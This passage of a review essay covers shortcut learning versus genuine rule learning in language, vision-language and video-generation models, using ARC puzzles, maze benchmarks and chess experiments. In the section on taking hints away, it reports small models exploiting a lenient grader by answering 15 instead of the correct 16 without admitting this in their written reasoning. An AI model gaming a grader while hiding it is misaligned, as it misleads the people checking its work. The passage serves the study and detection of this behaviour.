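The researchers then tried a training method called task scrubbing. It trains an extra classifier to identify the task from the model's visual features, and changes those features to make the task harder to identify, so the instruction becomes the more dependable guide. In the cube test, π0's shortcut rate fell from 100% to 0% and its success on swapped trials rose from 0% to 62%, while its success on the usual pairing fell from 94% to 85%. The method was less reliable for π0.5, which still had a shortcut rate of 39% and succeeded on only 57% of trials with the usual pairing.

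These rates come from an extreme case with only two tasks, where the cue matched the task in every demonstration. Nothing in that training indicated whether to follow the instruction or the background. By contrast, an image generator's training pictures include some clocks that don't show 10:10, which provide at least some evidence that the hands should match the time in the caption.

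## Can a correct answer come from the wrong rule?

Wrong outputs often contain clues about the rule a model used, but correct answers contain fewer because several rules can lead to the same answer. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *A2RBench*. A model sees that [1, 2] becomes [2, 4] and [3, 4] becomes [6, 8], and has to transform [5, 6]. It might infer "double every number" or the narrower rule "double the first number, then double the second". Both give [10, 12], and only a longer list would distinguish the two rules.

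Ma and colleagues treat the simplest rule that fits the examples as the right one. In theory, that is the rule the shortest computer program can carry out. Nobody can calculate that length in general, so they have an AI model judge whether a correct answer came from the simplest rule, a needlessly complicated one, or flawed logic.

This kind of judging requires a model that can write down its rule, so the studies below use language and vision-language models instead of image generators.

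### Asking for the rule

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on one set of these puzzles.

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) presents easier puzzles based on 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, or 480 grids in total. The variety matters because a solver might get one counting puzzle right without counting.

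Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave these puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the grids either as pictures or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. They had to return both the finished grid and the rule. The researchers then sorted the rules into three classes:

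- *Intended*: the rule uses the concept that the puzzle is about.
- *Unintended*: the rule fits all the example pairs but misses the concept.
- *Incorrect*: the rule doesn't fit the examples.

When four people labelled the same 192 rules separately, any two of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average (κ = 0.70).

In one puzzle, the input is a strip of coloured cells, with each colour labelled by an arbitrary digit, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer. For example, both rules give 4 for the strip 7, 4, 2. But if the first two cells swap places, the answer should be 7, and Claude's rule still gives 4.

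With text input and access to Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right. People got 73% right on their first try. But 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Excluding rules that were missing or too unclear to classify raises the human figure to 9%.

Among all the rules that fitted the examples, whether or not the final grid was right, an average of about 30% were unintended with text input and 27% with pictures. The share was highest for puzzles about which shape is on top of a stack, at 71% with text. In one of these, Claude identified the bottom shape by its density, meaning its number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around it. A partly covered shape has cells missing, so its density is often low. The rule works on all the test grids for that puzzle, so exposing it would take a different kind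 of grid, such as one with a solid square lying mostly uncovered beneath a thin ring.

Many other unintended rules evidently failed even on the test grids. The published percentages imply that, on text puzzles, o3's grid was right in about 264 of 275 cases (96%) when it stated the intended rule, compared with about 76 of 137 (55%) when it stated an unintended one. Harder puzzles may account for some of this difference.

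The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because they saw pictures, had no digits to sort, and might have used similar tricks with text input. But o3 had much the same problem with pictures, where 30% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The digits can't be the whole explanation, then, although some of these rules may come from misreading the grid.

In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?". GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67% over two runs. This test doesn't rely on the model's account of its own method. The fall suggests that the model depended on the usual digits, but doesn't show why. The model may have used numerical tricks like Claude's, or it may have had more practice with grids in that format.

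### Too high in text, too low in pictures

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because of panic.

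The table compares each model's accuracy with the share of puzzles for which it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. All three models had access to Python. The rule figures for text are derived from the study's published percentages.

| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Pictures: right grid | Pictures: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
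| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Text input gives a model the exact contents of every cell, so it can usually apply whatever rule it finds. The digits also add patterns unrelated to the concept. A model can then get the correct answer with an unintended rule, so accuracy overstates how often o3 and Gemini found the intended one.

When the task is shown as an image, the model first has to read the grid. It may get the grid's size wrong or put a shape one cell too far to the left, and a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Beger and colleagues found visual errors like these in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. A model can therefore state the intended rule and still give a wrong answer.

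Results with Python support this explanation, because models can use it to analyse the image. Without Python, o3 answered only 5.6% of the picture puzzles correctly, although it stated the intended rule for about 30% of them. With Python, it answered 29.2% correctly and stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Better reading of the grid seems to have helped o3 carry out rules it could already state.

Claude's results with text are different. Its accuracy is close to the share of tasks for which it states the intended rule, because it produces right grids from other rules about as often as it produces wrong grids despite stating the intended rule. It states the intended rule as often as o3 does, but its accuracy is 20 points lower. A few of those points come from answers in the wrong format, and accepting other formats would raise Claude's accuracy to 59.2%.

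### How far to trust a stated rule

All these figures are valid only if the model used the rule it stated. As a check, Beger and colleagues compared each rule with the grid that came with it. The two matched in over 90% of cases for every model and format.

That is useful, but it shows only that the stated rule could have produced the grid, because a different rule could produce the same grid. A wrong grid that matches an unintended rule is better evidence of which rule the model used, because a model using the intended rule would be unlikely to produce that grid by accident.

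A model's stated rule can also change from one attempt to the next. When the researchers ran 48 test grids three times, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. The overall percentages were stable, so they are more reliable than any single example, including Claude's rule for the strip.

### Taking the hint away

A more direct approach is to remove the suspected cue and see whether the answer is still right. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, did this with small language models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on maths and code questions. They class an answer as shortcut reasoning if it passes only while a hint or a loophole in the grading is present. For the maths questions, they used three setups:

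1. The prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain number, which is the correct one. The researchers remove that sentence and ask again.
2. During training, each question's index number is its answer. The researchers remove this pattern and test the trained model.
3. During training, the grader accepts any answer that is correct or divisible by 5. The researchers mark the same answers with a proper grader.

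In an example from the third setup, the model had to find the constant term of (1 + x²)(1 − 1/x)⁶. It correctly worked out that two parts contribute 1 and 15, wrote that adding them gives the constant term, and then answered 15. The correct answer is 16, which, unlike 15, isn't divisible by 5. The model didn't mention the grader's preference anywhere in its written reasoning.

In an example from the second setup, the trained model was asked how many students take only a maths class. Without the hint, it correctly calculated 39, then changed its answer to 28 on the grounds that this would fit "typical problem constraints and options", although the question had no options.

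Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o read the responses, without the questions or hints, and flag shortcuts. Its F1 scores were 0.59 to 0.66 on maths and 0.22 to 0.63 on code. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of shortcuts caught, and a perfect score is 1. If half the responses were shortcuts, flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.67.

Their detector interrupts the model after each step of its reasoning, makes it answer, and measures how concentrated its probabilities are on particular answers. Models taking a shortcut tended to settle on an answer early. The detector did better than GPT-4o in nearly every comparison, although it was much less reliable on code than on maths.

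The removal test can be wrong in both directions. If a model can solve a question 60% of the time without the hint, a single rerun will fail 40% of the time, and the test will wrongly class the original answer as a shortcut. Several reruns would reduce this problem. As with blind tests, a model that passes without the hint may also still have used it when it was there.

The tester also has to know what to remove. In the strip puzzle, the tester would give the colours different digits and check whether the answer is still the middle colour.

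### Using the same rule in other ways

Someone who understands a puzzle can usually do more than complete it. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five models the example pairs from 400 ARC puzzles and set five further tasks for each one:

1. Write a program that carries out the rule.
2. Decide which of five new pairs follow the rule.
3. Make up a new pair that follows it.
4. Repair a pair that breaks it.
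5. Work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

They also wrote 50 new puzzles, which the models couldn't have seen in training. The "if independent" column shows how often a model would pass all five tasks if success on one were unrelated to success on the others. It is the product of the model's five success rates.

| Model | ARC: usual test | ARC: all five tasks | ARC: if independent | New: usual test | New: all five tasks |
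|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 17% | 2% |

Much of these large drops comes from multiplying probabilities, as the "if independent" column shows. The models did better than they would have if their results on each form were independent, because a puzzle that is easy in one form tends to be easy in the others.

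The researchers tested whether giving a model different tasks exposes failures more often than repeating one task. They used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2% when given the same task five times. Without the task of making up a new pair, the rates were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of the failures on these puzzles therefore look like ordinary unreliability, which repeating one task would also have shown.

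MiniMax beats Kimi by about ten points on the usual test, but Kimi passes all five tasks almost twice as often. The usual score would therefore mislead someone choosing between them for work that involves reusing a rule.

On the new puzzles, Claude produced the right grid 64% of the time but a correct program only 25% of the time. Claude may have found rules that worked for one grid but not in general. But programs are also tested more strictly, since each must work on many grids, and the examples sometimes allow more than one reasonable rule. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one colleague could solve it. They didn't measure how people do on the five further tasks, so a good human score on those is unknown.

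The programs also help check stated rules. On the ARC puzzles, when a model's program was right on the original examples and test grid, about 9% of its answers on tasks 2, 3 and 5 were still wrong. Only 21.1% of those wrong answers agreed with the program, so most of the mistakes didn't come from applying a slightly faulty program. Each task was a fresh conversation, so the model may have inferred a different rule the second time. Even a correct program is weak evidence of the rule a model will use in its next answer.

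### Solving a picture of a maze in text

Cases where the unexpected method works are the hardest to judge. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) introduces MazeBench, a set of 110 maze pictures for vision-language models. The model writes the shortest path as a list of moves or answers that no path exists, whereas image generators draw their paths. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 100 core mazes, but 15 with reasoning turned off.

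Rodríguez Salgado concludes that the models turn the picture into a text grid and search it step by step. The search resembles breadth-first search (BFS), a standard algorithm that checks every cell one move from the start, then every cell two moves away, and so on.

The clearest evidence comes from Claude models, whose reasoning is visible. They list the walls and openings row by row, then try routes and back up when they hit a wall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this even when the prompt told it not to make a grid. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is less direct. It solves far more mazes when it can reason at length, and it uses about 2,200 tokens per solved maze.

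Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 of the core mazes from pictures and 90 from correct text grids. As with the ConceptARC pictures, its low score on the maze pictures came mainly from misreading the images.

GPT-5.5 solved four of ten very hard 20×20 mazes. Three of those four had no path, so a model that always answered "no path" would have scored three. The other seven mazes had a path, and GPT-5.5 found it in only one of them.

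Rodríguez Salgado attributes this drop to the search exceeding the model's token limit. That explains two of the six failures, where the answer was cut off. In another, the model wrongly reported that there was no path. In the remaining three, it gave the right length but a path that wasn't in the answer key. The key lists at most 50 shortest paths per maze, so a correct path could have been marked wrong if the maze had more than 50.

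### Is a different method a shortcut?

One view is that searching a grid is a good way to solve a maze. It accounts for the walls and works for any layout. It isn't a shortcut in the usual sense because it doesn't depend on a cue that happens to correlate with the right answer.

Millière and Rathkopf defend this view in general terms. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model's method lacks generality because it differs from a person's. In their view, a model with an unusual but general algorithm for addition can add, while one with a giant table of memorised sums can't, because the table doesn't help with new sums. They are also cautious about drawing conclusions from failures caused by a token limit, which they compare to a student who can solve a problem with pen and paper but not mentally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) relates this to what the primatologist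 Frans de Waal called anthropodenial, and warns equally against the opposite error of seeing human abilities in a model too readily.

Some of the unintended rules in ConceptARC are hard to classify as shortcuts or general rules. Claude's rule of sorting the digits that represent colours is a clear shortcut, because it fails as soon as the colours change. But in a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether the empty area next to a cell was connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues class this as unintended, because it replaces containment with local connections between cells. Yet computer programs commonly use such connections to work out what lies outside a shape. Gemini's version has a flaw, since cells in the middle of a thick shape don't touch any empty area, but the basic idea is general.

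The 30% figure therefore includes both rules that gave the right answer by luck and nonhuman rules that might work on many tasks. Beger and colleagues are concerned about the unintended rules, though they don't call them wrong. They argue that ARC is meant to test humanlike abstraction, and that people will find it easier to work with systems that share their concepts.

Rodríguez Salgado makes a similar objection about mazes. If the benchmark is meant to measure visual planning, a score of 96% from searching text doesn't show that a model can plan visually. People, by contrast, can trace even a 20×20 maze in seconds, he says, although he didn't time any. The objection matters in practice because the models' method needs a picture that can be turned into rows and columns, so it wouldn't work for following one cable through a tangle.

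The two views are compatible if we treat the score as evidence only about grid mazes. GPT-5.5 can solve most of them up to 13×13, and someone who only needs the route has little reason to care how. Tracing a path by eye is a separate ability, which pictures of tangled cables could test. If GPT-5.5 did as well on those as on the mazes, the objection would be much weaker.

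## What is the evidence that generators learn rules and not only patterns?

Some researchers have tested for rule learning by giving a general video generator tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do. Others have trained a model on one kind of puzzle and then tested it on changed versions. Several of these models do better than they could by copying familiar cases, but most of the tests change a puzzle's size or appearance and keep its rule the same.

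### Sixty-two tasks for one video generator

At Google DeepMind, Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 a starting picture and an instruction for each of 62 tasks, and generated 12 videos per task. The tasks included tracing the edges in a photo, sorting numbers, rolling a burrito and finding a way through a maze. The team also measured Veo 3's performance on seven tasks more carefully. Robert Geirhos, a member of the team, was the first author of the paper that defined shortcut learning.

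Veo 3 did far better than Veo 2, which came out only months before. Besides the gain on small mazes described earlier, it got better at lining up all the animals in a picture. Veo 3 drew the right number of animals in up to 93% of cases within ten tries, while Veo 2 did about as well as guessing.

Wiedemer and colleagues argue that Veo 3 can solve many tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for and shows early forms of visual reasoning. They don't claim that it is reliable or matches specialised systems. On edge detection, it scored 0.77, against 0.90 for the best specialised system. They regard their results as a lower bound on its ability, partly because its performance depends so much on the wording of the prompt. On one symmetry task, scores for the best and worst prompts differed by 64 percentage points.

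They also take any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, which is lenient. A model with a 10% chance of getting a task right by luck in each video would get at least one of 12 videos right 72% of the time (1 − 0.9^12). The tasks may not have been new to the model either, since web-scale training video presumably includes some people solving mazes.

A language model rewrites the prompts before Veo receives them, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this rewriter probably supplied the answers to the Sudokus. For mazes and symmetry, they checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve the tasks from the picture alone, so the rewriter is less likely to have supplied those answers.

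A single shortcut couldn't explain success on so many different tasks, but a model might use a different familiar pattern for each one. Veo 3 separated objects from their background better when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one (0.74 against 0.66), which the researchers suggest may be due to green screens in the training videos. On analogies about rotating or mirroring an object, both versions of Veo scored below the 33% expected from guessing. Scores below chance, like BERT's 0% on some sentence types, suggest that the model consistently applies a wrong rule.

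Wiedemer and colleagues compare the frames of a video to the written steps of a language model's reasoning, and call this "chain-of-frames". If the comparison is right, a model generating a video of a maze being solved should compute the route as it generates the frames.

### When a maze video settles on its route

*Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026) tested this by looking at unfinished videos from two open models, Wan2.2-14B and HunyuanVideo-1.5. In most of the puzzles, an elf must cross a grid to reach a gift without stepping into a lake.

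At any denoising step, researchers can convert the network's prediction into its current estimate of the finished video and watch it. The conversion is similar to the one described earlier for noise predictions.

To extract the route, Newman and colleagues counted the pixels in each grid cell that differed from the background, summing the counts over all frames. Cells the elf passed through have high counts. The researchers then used cosine similarity to compare the counts from an early estimate with those from the finished video. The similarity is 1 when the movement is distributed across the cells in the same way.

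On 4×4 mazes, the similarity averaged 0.93 after 5 of Wan2.2's 40 denoising steps and was nearly perfect after 10. HunyuanVideo showed the same pattern over its 8 steps. The route also depended heavily on the starting noise. When the researchers added noise back to an unfinished video and let the model complete it again, the new route differed from the old one by at most 25% on this scale, compared with 68% for routes from different starting noise.

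This doesn't fit a literal chain of frames, because the whole route takes shape early, across all frames at once. He and colleagues saw something similar in VGI-Bench, where wrong solutions were usually wrong as soon as they became visible.

Newman and colleagues call this early plan commitment, but the timing alone can't show whether there was a plan. Each denoising step runs the entire network, so a model could compute a route in the first few steps, but it could also reproduce one from a similar training video just as early.

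Early commitment may also have a more general cause. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained generators to draw moves in chess, Go and maze-like puzzles, and found early commitment in every task they checked. They argue that the possible moves look so different from each other that even a very noisy picture soon matches one of them better than the rest. That would happen whether the model's preference for a move came from a rule or from memory.

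### Long routes and tempting shortcuts

In the elf puzzles, route length was the main predictor of failure. On 8×8 grids, its correlation with success was −0.81, while the share of the grid covered by lakes had almost no correlation. Wan2.2 reliably solved mazes that needed up to 9 steps, but it solved fewer than 10% of those needing 13 or more.

Part of the problem was that the elf ran out of time in a five-second video. Newman and colleagues therefore used the last good frame of one video as the first frame of the next, which raised success on routes of 10 to 13 steps from 16.4% to 67.3%. This method used up to three times as much computing. Both with and without it, a program that knew where the lakes were picked the most promising attempts. The 67.3% therefore measures the model and the program together, but the increase shows that many of the failures on long mazes weren't failures to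 find the way.

The researchers also built a few mazes to isolate particular difficulties. The table shows the share of single attempts that succeeded:

| Maze | Steps needed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Gift very close, nothing in the way | 1–2 | 60% |
| One narrow corridor between lakes | 3–7 | 69% |
| Gift almost next to the elf, lake in between | 4–5 | 6% |
| Gift nearby, long wall of lakes in between | 8 | 29% |

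The third row is the most revealing because it is a conflict test of the kind described in the first section. "Move towards the gift" works on many ordinary mazes but fails on these. The routes are short enough for Wan2.2, but the model usually failed, most often by sending the elf straight through the lake. In the fourth row, it usually failed by moving the gift closer to the elf.

The corridor mazes are evidence of rule learning. Lakes covered more than three-quarters of the grid, yet the elf usually stayed on the path. Wan2.2 seems able to follow a corridor, but it tends to head straight for the gift when the gift is close. There were only two to four mazes of each kind, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between 69% and 6% is hard to dismiss.

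### Training on one kind of maze

In *Reasoning via Video*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model themselves, as Zhou and colleagues did. They trained a separate copy of a small version of Wan2.2 for each of five puzzles: regular mazes, irregular mazes with curved paths, 3D mazes, Trapfield (where the player avoids trap squares instead of walls) and Sokoban (where the player pushes a box).

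Their benchmark, VR-Bench, has two main scores. The success rate counts any video in which the moving object ends up at the goal, even if it went through a wall. Exact match requires the object to follow the shortest correct path all the way. The original model had an exact match of 0% on all five puzzles. This table gives exact match after training:

| Trained on | Same puzzle, same style | Same puzzle, two new styles | Best on any other puzzle |
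|---|---|---|---|
| Regular maze | 33.3% | 1.4%, 23.6% | 5.6% |
| Irregular maze | 56.9% | 22.2%, 15.3% | 0% |
| 3D maze | 65.3% | 43.1%, 50.0% | 5.6% |
| Trapfield | 38.9% | 9.7%, 0% | 0% |
| Sokoban | 4.2% | 0%, 1.4% | 1.4% |

The second column of figures is for tests that changed only the surface, such as the textures of the walls and floor. The model trained on 3D mazes still did well, while the one trained on Trapfield nearly always failed. If the Trapfield model had learned only to avoid traps, whatever they looked like, its score should have dropped much less.

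The last column shows results on a different kind of puzzle from the one used in training, and almost nothing carried over. Judging by the percentages, there were about 72 test items per puzzle, so 5.6% is four mazes. Some of the training and test puzzles share a rule. For example, regular and irregular mazes both require the player to stay in the corridors, but the model trained on irregular mazes got no regular maze exactly right.

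Wan and colleagues are more optimistic about this transfer because the success rates rose much more. For example, the copy trained on Trapfield reached the goal in 93.1% of regular mazes. But on average it left the correct path about 11% of the way along, and it never followed that path to the end, so its high success rate is weak evidence that it had learned to respect walls.

Exact match may be too strict, however. Newman and colleagues object that many mazes have several valid routes, and that a small error in tracking the object can make a correct video fail. The true rate of legal solutions is therefore probably between the two scores. In Zhou and colleagues' Bagel experiment, training on small hexagonal mazes helped with square and triangular ones, which suggests that some transfer between shapes is possible.

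Transfer to harder mazes was mixed too. After training only on easy irregular mazes, the model's exact-match scores were 83.3% on easy mazes, 66.7% on medium and 54.2% on hard. Wan and colleagues conclude that it learned a strategy that scales to larger mazes, which looks right for irregular mazes. On Trapfield, however, the corresponding scores were 62.5%, 0% and 12.5%.

### From 2% to 97%

ViGoR-Bench reports the largest improvement. Han and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen-Image-Edit on 10,000 mazes of a single size. They started with supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce solved mazes. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and learns to favor the kinds that earn a high reward. The test mazes ranged from 2×2 to 7×7.

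| Training mazes | Older version: supervised | Older version: plus reinforcement | Newer version: supervised | Newer version: plus reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 27% | 60% | 11% | 59% |
| 6×6 | 42% | 80% | 43% | 81% |
| 8×8 | 39% | 72% | 39% | 97% |

Before training, the older version solved no mazes and the newer one solved 2%. The fine-tuned model that scored 43% in the earlier maze table was the newer version after supervised training on 6×6 mazes.

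A score of 97% rules out many simple shortcuts. A model that drew a fairly direct line to the exit, or stepped around only the nearest walls, would fail far more of the larger mazes. The model also could not have memorised solutions for the test sizes, because all of its training mazes were 8×8. Whatever it learned must take account of nearly all the walls that affect the route.

But the test mazes were all smaller than the training mazes. A 7×7 maze looks much like part of an 8×8 one, so the model didn't have to extend its method to longer routes. The models trained on 4×4 mazes had a harder test because some of the test mazes were larger than those they had trained on. If each of the six test sizes was equally common, a model that solved every maze up to 4×4 and nothing larger would score 50%. The measured scores of 59% and 60% therefore require some success on larger mazes, but perhaps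 not much. Similarly, a model trained on 6×6 mazes could score 83% without solving any 7×7 mazes.

Han and colleagues also conclude that training on harder mazes improves performance on easier ones. The newer version's scores of 59%, 81% and 97% support this. The older version did worse after training on 8×8 mazes than after training on 6×6 ones, so the pattern may not be general.

### Reading the board or copying a similar one

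Kang and colleagues' video models tended to imitate the most similar training case when a ball moved at an unfamiliar speed. Razlighi and colleagues tested directly for this kind of copying in chess. They trained an image model on three million chess puzzles to take a picture of the board and mark the piece to move in blue and its destination in red. They did not give the model the rules, but 97.0% of its moves are legal.

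For comparison, they looked up the training position with the fewest differing squares and played its move on the new board. They also removed or shifted one piece in each test puzzle, then used the chess engine Stockfish to check whether the original move was still best.

| | Image model | Copying the nearest position |
|---|---|---|
| Best move, all puzzles | 56.0% | 18.6% |
| Best move, puzzles least like the training data | 50.4% | 8.7% |
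| Keeps its move when that move is still best | 82.3% | 36.2% |
| Keeps its move when another is now best | 35.3% | 32.1% |
| Finds the new best move | 39.5% | 6.7% |

Copying from similar positions can't explain these results, at least if similarity means the number of matching squares. The model might use a subtler measure of similarity, such as the arrangement of pieces around the king. Still, its choices respond to the changes that matter, although it plays the outdated move in about a third of the cases where it shouldn't.

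Razlighi and colleagues also ran a version of the test suggested earlier for tic-tac-toe, comparing a model's denoising errors on correct and incorrect moves. They drew every legal move for 1,000 puzzles and measured the model's denoising error on each picture. The move with the lowest error was correct in 67.0% of puzzles, while a single picture drawn by the model was correct 57.1% of the time. The model can therefore recognise some correct moves that it often fails to draw, although comparing errors had the advantage of a list of legal moves.

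The image model also shows signs of lookahead. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the opponent's likely reply from the model's internal activity, even though the model only has to draw its own move. The classifier's average precision was 47.8%, compared with 40.9% for one given a description of the board and the correct first move. The gap is modest, but a model that only looked up moves would be unlikely to encode this extra information.

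In another task, the model had to find the route with the lowest total penalty over floor, mud and sand, which added 1, 2 and 4 points per square. These penalties did not appear in the pictures or the prompts. The shortcut of ignoring the terrain and taking the fewest steps would be right on 59.2% of the maps, and the model was right on 87.5%. The researchers then made 500 maps with a strip of high-penalty ground, where the best route crossed the strip on half the maps and went around it on the other half. The shortcut would score 50% on these, but the model scored 85.0%.

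The results on the queens puzzle are weaker. Bagel was trained on 4×4 boards and could have succeeded by learning just two arrangements. Razlighi and colleagues made such memorization harder by using boards from 8×8 to 10×10 and leaving whole families of solutions out of the training data. On these unseen families, the model placed a queen that left the puzzle solvable 85.2% of the time. Choosing a random unattacked square would have worked 71.2% of the time, and copying from the nearest training board would have worked 62.3% of the time. On 11×11 and 12×12 boards, the model's lead over random placement shrank to about 7 percentage points.

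### A fork in the path

A simpler experiment shows when a model learns a rule. Razlighi and colleagues drew mazes in which two mirror-image corridors lead from the start. A single wall blocks one of them, up to 12 squares from the start. Every maze has a twin with the wall in the other corridor, so a model that ignores the wall will be right half the time.

Researchers gave video models the same amount of training on the same 40,000 mazes. One model had to draw only the first move. It responded to walls one or two squares away, but did no better than guessing when the wall was five or more squares away. Another model had to draw the next eight moves. Its first move was almost always right with walls up to eight squares away, and right 91.6% of the time with walls twelve squares away.

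The distant wall affects the first move in both cases, but drawing the route trains the model on many small steps, each with the relevant part of the corridor close by. The first-move model could also learn the rule, and with eight times as much training it solved every test maze. This fits the earlier point that, under the denoising loss, what a model learns depends on how much each part of the rule helps it match the training pictures.

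Next, the researchers changed the layout so that the corridors met at a right angle. They compared two classifiers, which only choose a direction, with a video model that draws the route.

| Model | Training layout | Right-angle layout |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the first move | 100% | 58.0% |
| Classifier trained on the first move and the route | 100% | 49.5% |
| Video model that draws the route | 98.4% | 94.0% |

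Both classifiers scored perfectly on the old layout but close to chance on the new one. They often chose a direction that had been common in training but led into a wall, which is a clear shortcut. The video model had learned something that still worked on the new layout.

This is good evidence that a generator can learn a rule where another model learns a shortcut, but it doesn't establish that generating pictures is the reason. The two kinds of model started from different pretrained networks, and the classifiers went through the training mazes 12 times while the video model saw them once. Testing the video model that draws only the first move, after enough training to solve the old layout, would help to separate these explanations. Generators aren't always better. In chess, a classifier designed to score pairs of squares solved 78.5% of the puzzles after eight passes through a million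 training puzzles, well ahead of the generators.

A video model may choose its move without using the continuation it draws. In chess, Razlighi and colleagues forced the video to show a different reply from the opponent, either a strong one that exposed the model's mistake or a weak one. The model's first move differed between the two conditions in only 0.8% of puzzles. Learning to draw continuations had improved the model's moves, but it didn't seem to use the drawn continuation when choosing them. This is another problem with comparing video frames to written reasoning.

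### Tasks left out of the training

Chess puzzles and forks each test a single skill. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) describes a much broader experiment, with a million training examples across 100 tasks. Its benchmark uses new examples of 50 of those tasks, plus 50 tasks that aren't in the training data. Programs score the videos, and the resulting model rankings agree closely with people's preferences.

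Wan2.2 improved on both the familiar and the new tasks as its training set grew. Its scores eventually levelled off on both, remaining lower on the new tasks than on the familiar ones and well below human scores. The researchers call the improvement on new tasks an early sign of generalisation.

A shortcut tied to one task's pictures couldn't produce this improvement. But a model can gain points on new tasks without learning new rules. The tasks share a template and a simple synthetic style, and the researchers noticed that training made the model better at following instructions and at controlled editing. A model that stops moving the camera or redrawing the scene will do better on almost any puzzle. The scoring also gives partial credit. In one task, a dot has to fetch a key and take it to the matching door. A video where the dot leaves the start and collects the key but never reaches a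 door earns 65% of the points.

To separate these effects, a tester could report how often the model completely solves a new task and compare that rate with the rate for a model trained on the same kinds of scene but without puzzles. If both models improved equally, the gain would have come from cleaner videos.

The suite's researchers also cite evidence that a model trained on their data keeps several possible solutions in its early denoising steps and gradually discards all but one, which they interpret as implicit reasoning. Razlighi and colleagues' mathematics suggests a more cautious reading. As described earlier, a model starts by moving toward an average of the possible pictures, so any model that is uncertain of the answer should show several faint solutions at once, however it arrived at them.

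### Keeping the maze and changing the rule

In most of the successful transfers, the rule stays the same and something else changes, such as the size of the maze in ViGoR or the angle of the corridors in the fork experiment. These changes can expose a shortcut, but they can't distinguish general knowledge of mazes from a narrow skill at drawing lines through white corridors. That narrow skill would be enough to score 97% on ViGoR's mazes.

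A better test would keep the picture the same and change the rule. Suppose a maze has two routes to the exit, with a blue door across the shorter one. The shortest path goes through the door if the instructions say doors are open, and takes the other route if they say doors are locked. A model that had learned only to match pictures to paths would draw the same path both times, so it would get at least one wrong.

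Failing this test wouldn't settle whether a model had learned rules, because a model trained with one fixed instruction may have learned to ignore the wording. Razlighi and colleagues' maze models always received the single word "Continue." A tester could therefore train both the maze-trained model and the model it came from on some mazes with doors, using both instructions. If the maze-trained model learned to handle the doors from far fewer examples, it must have learned something about routes and barriers that it could reuse. To check that its advantage didn't come just from practice at drawing neat red lines, the tester could include a third model that had only practised tracing printed paths.

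## How can a benchmark be built so that shortcuts fail?

Designers can look for shortcuts before releasing a benchmark, while they can still change the questions. They can also choose an answer format or a scoring rule that makes shortcuts less useful. Each method has drawbacks, and some introduce new shortcuts.

### Training a model on the test

A blind test measures what a model can already answer without the image. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* proposes that designers also train a blind model on the benchmark itself, to find out what a model could learn from patterns in the questions and answers. The procedure is a form of cross-validation:

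1. Split the test questions at random into five groups.
2. Train a text-only language model on the questions, options and answers in four of the groups.
3. Test it on the fifth group.
4. Repeat until every group has had its turn as the fifth.

Every question then has an exposure score from a model that never trained on that question. The score is the probability the model gives to the right option if the question is multiple-choice, and reflects how close the model's answer is to the correct one if the question is numerical.

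The researchers tried this on VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about counts, sizes, distances and directions in videos of rooms. It took 36 minutes on one GPU, and the training raised the blind model's score from 24.7 to 42.7.

An ordinary blind test can miss this kind of exposure. MMStar is a benchmark whose designers had already removed questions that language models could answer blind. Before training, the model scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5), but training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. On MMMU, by contrast, training added nothing, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions blind, presumably from what it already knew.

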